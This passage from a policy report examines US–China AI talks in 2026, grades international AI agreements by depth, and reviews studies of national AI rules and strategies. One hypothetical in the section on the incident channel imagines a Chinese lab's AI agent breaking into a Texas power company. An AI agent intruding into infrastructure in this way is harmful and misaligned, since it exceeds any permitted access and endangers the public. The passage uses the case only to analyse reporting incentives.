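Bessent's 14 May 2026 announcement about keeping the most powerful models from terrorists and other rogue actors was therefore a new start, but the two sides described it differently. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, as Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) recounts. The ministry didn't mention a protocol or rogue actors. At the end of the month, Hegseth said only that the countries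 would keep discussing whether to set guardrails together.

Preparations continued over the summer, partly through Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who sounded out Chinese officials on American proposals, according to ThePrint. Xi visited Washington in late September, and the governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

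The United States and China did not quite agree on what to call the dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

On 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report on the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contains no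 news of the testing exchange or the protocol.

The protocol seems to have become part of the wider dialogue. Neither government has announced a finished version, and the results of the September and November meetings include no specific measure to stop terrorists from obtaining models. This is disappointing, because the two governments' interests were closest on this part of the agenda. Officials might have started with a practical step, such as a common standard for protecting a model's files from theft.

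The military agreement is broader than the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons, but its meaning is uncertain. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then spoke of "major" operations. The first wording would prevent a drone from choosing a tank as a target by itself, while the second would allow a general to launch a thousand drones and let them choose every target, because a human had started the operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

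The incident channel is also unfinished. Public statements don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz points out that nobody has defined which incidents would count. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other of events such as an unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, or unidentified objects on their missile warning systems.

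Suppose a Chinese laboratory finds that one of its AI agents has broken into a power company in Texas. A quick warning would help the Americans shut the agent out, and might persuade them that the attack wasn't deliberate. But it would also reveal what the agent can do and embarrass the laboratory. Officials who can choose whether an incident is serious enough to report may well decide that it isn't. Even when a hotline works, officials may refuse to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

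Both countries take part in the dialogue, the incident channel and the military understanding. The dialogue and the channel get grade 1 (regular talks). The military understanding barely gets grade 2 (common principles), because neither government has said what it would do differently.

Bessent said that competition over AI wouldn't affect the military understanding, but the AI talks may be more vulnerable to other disputes. China suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, although neither country's interest in the climate had changed. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese officials prepared the AI dialogue during trade consultations. The trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi are due to discuss its future at the G20 summit in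 mid-December.

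## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The American and Chinese governments have promised each other very little about AI in general, yet both endorsed common technical texts on medical devices and self-driving vehicles. The table ranks the arrangements from all seven cases, and the two governments' own talks, from deepest to shallowest. "Military value" means how much an army could gain or lose from a firm rule on the subject. "Regulators" shows whether authorities with legal powers supervised the field before governments began to agree on AI. "Checking" means how easily outsiders could tell whether anyone was breaking a firm rule.

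| Arrangement | Scope | Grade | Participation | Military value | Regulators | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General | 5 (provisional) | 27; neither power | Low | Yes | Medium |
| UN Regulation 185 on automated driving | Sector | 4 (provisional) | Up to 62; neither | Low | Yes | Medium |
| UN global regulation on automated driving | Sector | 3 | 13 votes in favour; both | Low | Yes | Medium |
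| Medical device forum | Sector | 3 | 12; both | Low | Yes | Easy |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Compute | 3 | 3; US only | High | Yes | Easy |
| Network of AI safety institutes | General | 3 | 10; US only | Varies | No | Medium |
| Talks on autonomous weapons | Sector | 2 | 128; both | High | No | Hard |
| Political declaration on military AI | Sector | 2 | 58; US only | High | No | Hard |
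| REAIM summit text of 2026 | Sector | 2 | 35; neither | High | No | Hard |
| US–China statements on nuclear and military decisions | Sector | 2 | 2; both | High | No | Hard |
| Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations | Compute | 2 | 25 and 10; US only | High | Yes | Medium |
| Council of Europe treaty | General | 2 | 47 by signature; US only | Low | Partly | Medium |
| Bletchley, New Delhi and Carolina texts | General | 2 | About 20 to 88; both | Varies | No | Varies |
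| Seoul statement and two Paris texts | General | 2 | 9 to about 60; one or neither | Varies | No | Varies |
| UN panel and dialogue | General | 1 | Open to all; US opposed the panel | Low | No | Varies |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | General | 1 | 29 at first; China only | Low | No | Varies |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | General | 1 | 2; both | High | No | Hard |
| Compute thresholds in national laws | Compute | None | No agreement | High | Partly | Hard |

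The last three columns are rough judgments. Anyone who fills them in already knows how the talks turned out, so it is easy to see a pattern that isn't there.

### Which feature fits the grades best

Six of the seventeen graded arrangements reach grade 3 or higher.

| Feature | Graded arrangements | Grade 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Sector scope | 7 | 3 |
| General scope | 8 | 2 |
| Compute scope | 2 | 1 |
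| Low military value | 7 | 4 |
| High military value | 7 | 1 |
| Established regulators | 6 | 5 |
| No established regulators, or only partly | 11 | 1 |

Scope does not explain the depth of cooperation well. The sector arrangements score only slightly higher than the general ones, and the deepest arrangement is a horizontal law. The three sector arrangements at grade 3 or above are civilian and the four below it are military, so the sector an agreement covers matters a great deal. The claim about scope is stronger if we exclude the military arrangements and the EU, which had a parliament and a court to build on. All three remaining sector arrangements then reach grade 3, compared with only one general arrangement, but two of those three are versions of the same vehicle rules.

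Military value fits the cases better, though there are exceptions in both directions. It was low for the Council of Europe treaty and the UN panel, yet neither made much progress. It was high for chipmaking equipment, which is why the United States wanted Dutch and Japanese help. High military value seems to discourage cooperation between rivals and encourage it between allies. Among arrangements that include both the United States and China, only those with low military value get beyond grade 2.

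International agreements are easiest to put into practice where a regulator is already established. If the medical device forum agrees on a code for a new kind of software fault, a regulator can add it to the form that manufacturers already fill in. A diplomat who signs a declaration in favour of safe AI has no form, inspectors or list of companies with which to carry it out. Armies also lack a comparable outside supervisor, because the ministry that would enforce a limit on autonomous weapons also buys them.

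Regulators make a technical agreement possible, but governments also have to want one. Pax Silica's members have export licensing offices but haven't promised to use them together. The United States and China both have vehicle regulators, but neither will accept foreign approvals of driverless cars. The safety institutes are an exception because they can work together even though they are new and mostly have no power over companies. They only compare test methods, and nobody has to act on the results.

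The effect of ease of checking is harder to judge. No subject that is hard to check gets beyond grade 2, but those subjects also have high military value and no established regulators. Medical scanners are the reverse on all three counts, so comparing them with drones can't show which feature mattered. The split between safety and security in American car policy is more informative because it arose within a single sector.

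### What the table leaves out

These cases were chosen to illustrate the three scopes, not sampled from all AI agreements. The rows aren't independent, since many of the same governments appear repeatedly. The counts also depend on grouping. Listing the six summit and G20 texts separately would give twelve general arrangements instead of eight, with still only two at grade 3 or higher.

The list of agreements leaves out some well-known texts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the G7's Hiroshima Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023 and, through the OECD, a framework in February 2025 for companies to report how they follow the code. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) calls UNESCO's voluntary recommendation on AI ethics the only AI document to win consensus among all recognised countries, although the United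 States was outside UNESCO when members adopted it in 2021. Both would probably get grade 2. Adding them would make general texts look shallower, but a fair search would also find shallow sector texts. The list also can't include subjects on which nobody opened talks, and many of those may be narrow.

The missing initiatives also suggest that participation depends partly on what a government gets for joining. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that about 40 states joined workshops under China's Global AI Governance Initiative, while around 100 sent representatives to a related group on building AI skills and capacity. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) found that none of the five Latin American countries that helped negotiate the Council of Europe treaty had signed it by July 2025. The treaty mostly imposes obligations,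 whereas China's new organisation offers training. The organisation's founders include Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil but no major Western economy, according to Lingua Sinica's *China and 28 Nations Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). All of these initiatives are general, so scope can't explain why some attracted more countries than others.

The scope column records what each agreement covers, not how its members regulate AI at home, and the two often differ. The EU and South Korea cooperate on medical devices despite having horizontal AI laws, while the United States signed a general treaty without having a horizontal law. Prabhakar and colleagues treat national AI policy as a portfolio of laws, guidance and spending, which makes it hard to label a whole country "sectoral". The table is therefore better evidence about which subjects suit an agreement than about which domestic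 laws make a country a good partner.

### General-purpose AI rules in twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, published by Josephine Schwab and colleagues in August 2026, covers domestic laws, bills, guidance and strategies from the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, none of which has a frontier developer. The researchers looked for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing or verifying AI, prohibiting uses or capabilities (and watching for breaches), and reporting serious incidents.

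The 101 relevant documents identified contain 382 provisions. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil together have more than half of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

Twenty-five of the instruments each deal with a single sector, and together they contain 97 of the provisions. Financial services has the most of these provisions, with 21, followed by digital services with 17 and criminal law with 12. Half the jurisdictions have no sectoral instruments.

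Few of the 97 provisions cover the five fields in which Turobov and colleagues want cooperation to begin. Health has 8, all from Singapore, and cybersecurity has 5, all from France. Education and the environment have none, and agriculture isn't among the nine sectors found. Governments could still cooperate on using AI in farming or schools, but they would have very few existing rules for general-purpose AI to align in these five fields. The comparison is a little unfair, because the study left out rules about less serious harms, including the classroom guidance it examined.

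### How financial supervisors make guidance count

The five financial instruments come from Britain, India, Israel, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. None is a statute, but four of them contain 15 of the 55 provisions that Schwab and colleagues class as "enforceable soft law" across the whole collection. India's has none because it is only an advisory committee's report.

A supervisor can influence how the firms it licenses use AI without waiting for a parliament to pass an AI law, because it already has a relationship with them. For example, a bank in Abu Dhabi might use an American developer's model to answer customers' questions. Guidance from the Central Bank of the UAE calls for qualified external reviewers to check the cybersecurity of outside AI suppliers every year. The guidance isn't law, but an expert consulted for the study said that a bank that ignores it risks its licence.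 The central bank already knows which banks to ask, and its staff talk to them regularly.

If the review finds a weakness, the bank can demand a fix or stop using the model, but the central bank has no authority over the developer in America. Across all the sectors, 25 of the 97 provisions apply to providers, the companies that supply AI. Only four call for testing the general-purpose model itself, and nobody can enforce them.

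Sector rules also keep the reporting triggers they had before AI. If the model gives thousands of customers the same bad loan advice but leaks no personal data, causes no outage and involves no suspicious payment, existing reporting duties may not apply. Another bank may have had the same problem the week before, and no authority would necessarily connect the two. Schwab and colleagues found no body in their sample responsible for combining reports about different models and companies.

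The figure of 15 out of 55 is partly a result of the coding rule. The researchers counted a "should" as enforceable if the body that wrote it had enforcement powers. Financial supervisors have such powers, so their recommendations count almost automatically, whether or not firms follow them. The researchers mostly didn't observe what firms do, but interviews gave them a few clues, including one from Chile, where a consumer agency's recommendation led chatbots on commercial websites to identify themselves as AI.

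Finance could be promising for international cooperation because bank supervisors already meet in bodies such as the Basel Committee, which includes both the United States and China. But the five documents rest on different kinds of authority. Israel's, for example, rests on its anti-money-laundering rules, and the Emirates' on consumer protection. A common rule would have to fit all of them, or supervisors would have to accept that each country will reach the same result in a different way.

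### Why a number is easier to align than a description

Seventeen jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or something close to it. Fifteen of them do so only by describing the model, naming the kind of content it produces, or both. The other two, the EU and South Korea, also include a compute threshold and a power to designate particular models.

Schwab and colleagues argue that how a policy defines the AI it covers matters for international alignment. If two countries use different thresholds, their negotiators can see the gap and choose a common figure. They can also agree on a shared list of designated models. Descriptions are harder to reconcile. Singapore's framework, for instance, covers AI that generates content, so it includes a small program that only writes advertisements but excludes a versatile model that generates nothing. A definition based on the range of tasks a system can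 perform would give the opposite result in both cases. There is no midpoint between the two definitions, and a company can't be sure whether either one covers its system until an official decides.

The argument is right about numerical thresholds but too pessimistic about definitions, which governments can copy, as the EU and the Council of Europe did from the OECD. Even a shared threshold only identifies which models to consider. South Korea attaches two further conditions to its threshold, so if it adopted the European figure, the two laws would still cover different models and impose different requirements.

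The study doesn't measure cooperation, and the similarity of two jurisdictions' rules doesn't show how closely they work together. It also leaves out defence, the United States and China. The sample was chosen for variety, and the study warns against generalising from it. It contributes a more exact account of regulators' role to the comparison of cases. Regulators can make even non-binding rules effective, but mainly for the companies they already supervise.

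### What national AI strategies share

A second study from August 2026, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026), covers far more countries in less detail. Faveri and Bhasin searched for national AI strategies in 205 states and territories and found 95. They left out those they couldn't obtain and most of those not in English, and counted updated versions separately, which gave them 74 national strategies to compare. They also included regional strategies from the EU, the African Union, and the Nordic and Baltic countries. For each strategy, they recorded which items on a long list of goals, methods and principles were present.

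| Item | National strategies that include it, of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Governments agree most on statements that commit them to little. Nearly all of them favour ethical AI, but fewer than 35 strategies mention human dignity, and fewer than 30 focus on legislation or regulation. Faveri and Bhasin call this "divergence-within-convergence", meaning that countries use the same language but do different things. Similarly, governments could endorse the same aims in the summit texts because none of them had to say how they would pursue those aims.

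Similar aims can also make countries rivals. In fifty-nine strategies, the government aims to make its country a leader in AI. Some mean only leadership in their own region, but at most a few of these countries can lead the world. More recent strategies may divide countries further. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI sovereignty is becoming a central principle of national policy. If every government adopted that principle, their strategies would look more alike, but each government would be trying to depend less on the others.

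The study provides weaker evidence on whether strategies are becoming more alike. It defines convergence as movement from different starting points, but a total of 71 out of 74 does not show change over time. Its charts show yearly counts rather than shares, and 18 of the 74 strategies are from 2019. If 12 of those 18 and all five from 2022 mentioned a principle, the chart would show a fall from 12 to five, even though the share had risen from two thirds to 100%. The study acknowledges this problem but says there are too few strategies per year for percentages to solve it.

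The study also cannot test the effect of scope, because it excluded strategies for single sectors. "International cooperation" was one of the items on its list, but the published text gives no total for it. The study does include a warning against treating similar policies as evidence of cooperation, or even as a first step towards it.

It is also unclear who influenced whom. African national strategies closely match the African Union's, and Faveri and Bhasin plausibly suggest that governments with little AI expertise used the regional text as a template. They also say that Ireland's 2024 strategy mirrors the European Commission's ambitions, but the EU strategy they name is from 2025. Ireland may have followed an earlier European plan, or the Commission may have drawn on what its members were already doing.

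### Whether narrow scope causes cooperation or follows it

The cases raise the same question about cause and effect. Governments may write sector rules mainly where cooperation was going to be easy anyway.

A made-up example shows how misleading this could be. Governments negotiate on twenty subjects, ten easy and ten hard. They agree on 80 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones, whether they use sector rules or general rules. They use sector rules for eight easy and two hard subjects, and general rules for the other ten. On average, they will agree on 8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 6.8 of the ten subjects with sector rules and 2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.2 = 3.2 of the ten with general rules. Sector rules would look more than twice as successful only because governments used them for more of the easy subjects.

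Researchers who study environmental treaties know this problem well. *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Mitchell 2006) compares the ozone treaty with the one on trade in endangered species. A limited number of factories made the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, while millions of people could trade illegally in animals and plants. This difference made the ozone treaty easier to enforce, but it also influenced the enforcement rules that governments wrote, so we can't attribute the whole difference in results to the rules. Similarly, so few companies make chipmaking equipment that controls on it were both an obvious policy to choose and a fairly easy one to coordinate.

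The states that join a treaty may also be those already inclined to comply. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, studied a commitment under the International Monetary Fund's treaty not to restrict payments for imports and similar transactions. States that made the commitment mostly kept it, but largely because of the conditions that had led them to make it. The legal promise itself seemed to add little. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed that selection bias was a problem but disputed the conclusion, arguing that a treaty can attract willing states and still constrain them later.

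Both selection and real effects may be happening with AI. The medical device principles look like selection, because some of the first regulators to report following them had also written them. China's mandatory standard for automated driving may be a real effect of the UN text.

Medical and vehicle regulators are much older than the AI agreements, so governments didn't create them with those agreements in mind. But danger and trade could have produced both the sector rules and the cooperation. Governments set up the regulators because the products could injure people, and they had reason to align their rules because companies sold the products abroad.

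Officials don't always choose a narrow scope for easy subjects, though. The negotiations on autonomous weapons were narrow but still very hard, while the Council of Europe chose a general text partly to make joining easier. At the G20, the United States preferred sector rules and also wanted fewer international institutions and processes. Because these cases don't follow one pattern, it isn't clear whether the way officials choose scope makes sector rules look better or worse than they are.

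Mitchell recommends comparing agreements that deal with similar problems, such as the various treaties on tuna fishing. For AI, one could follow a single regulator as its country's laws change. South Korea, for example, reported following the medical device principles before and after its horizontal law took effect. The law doesn't seem to have disrupted that cooperation in its first eight months, at least by South Korea's own account.
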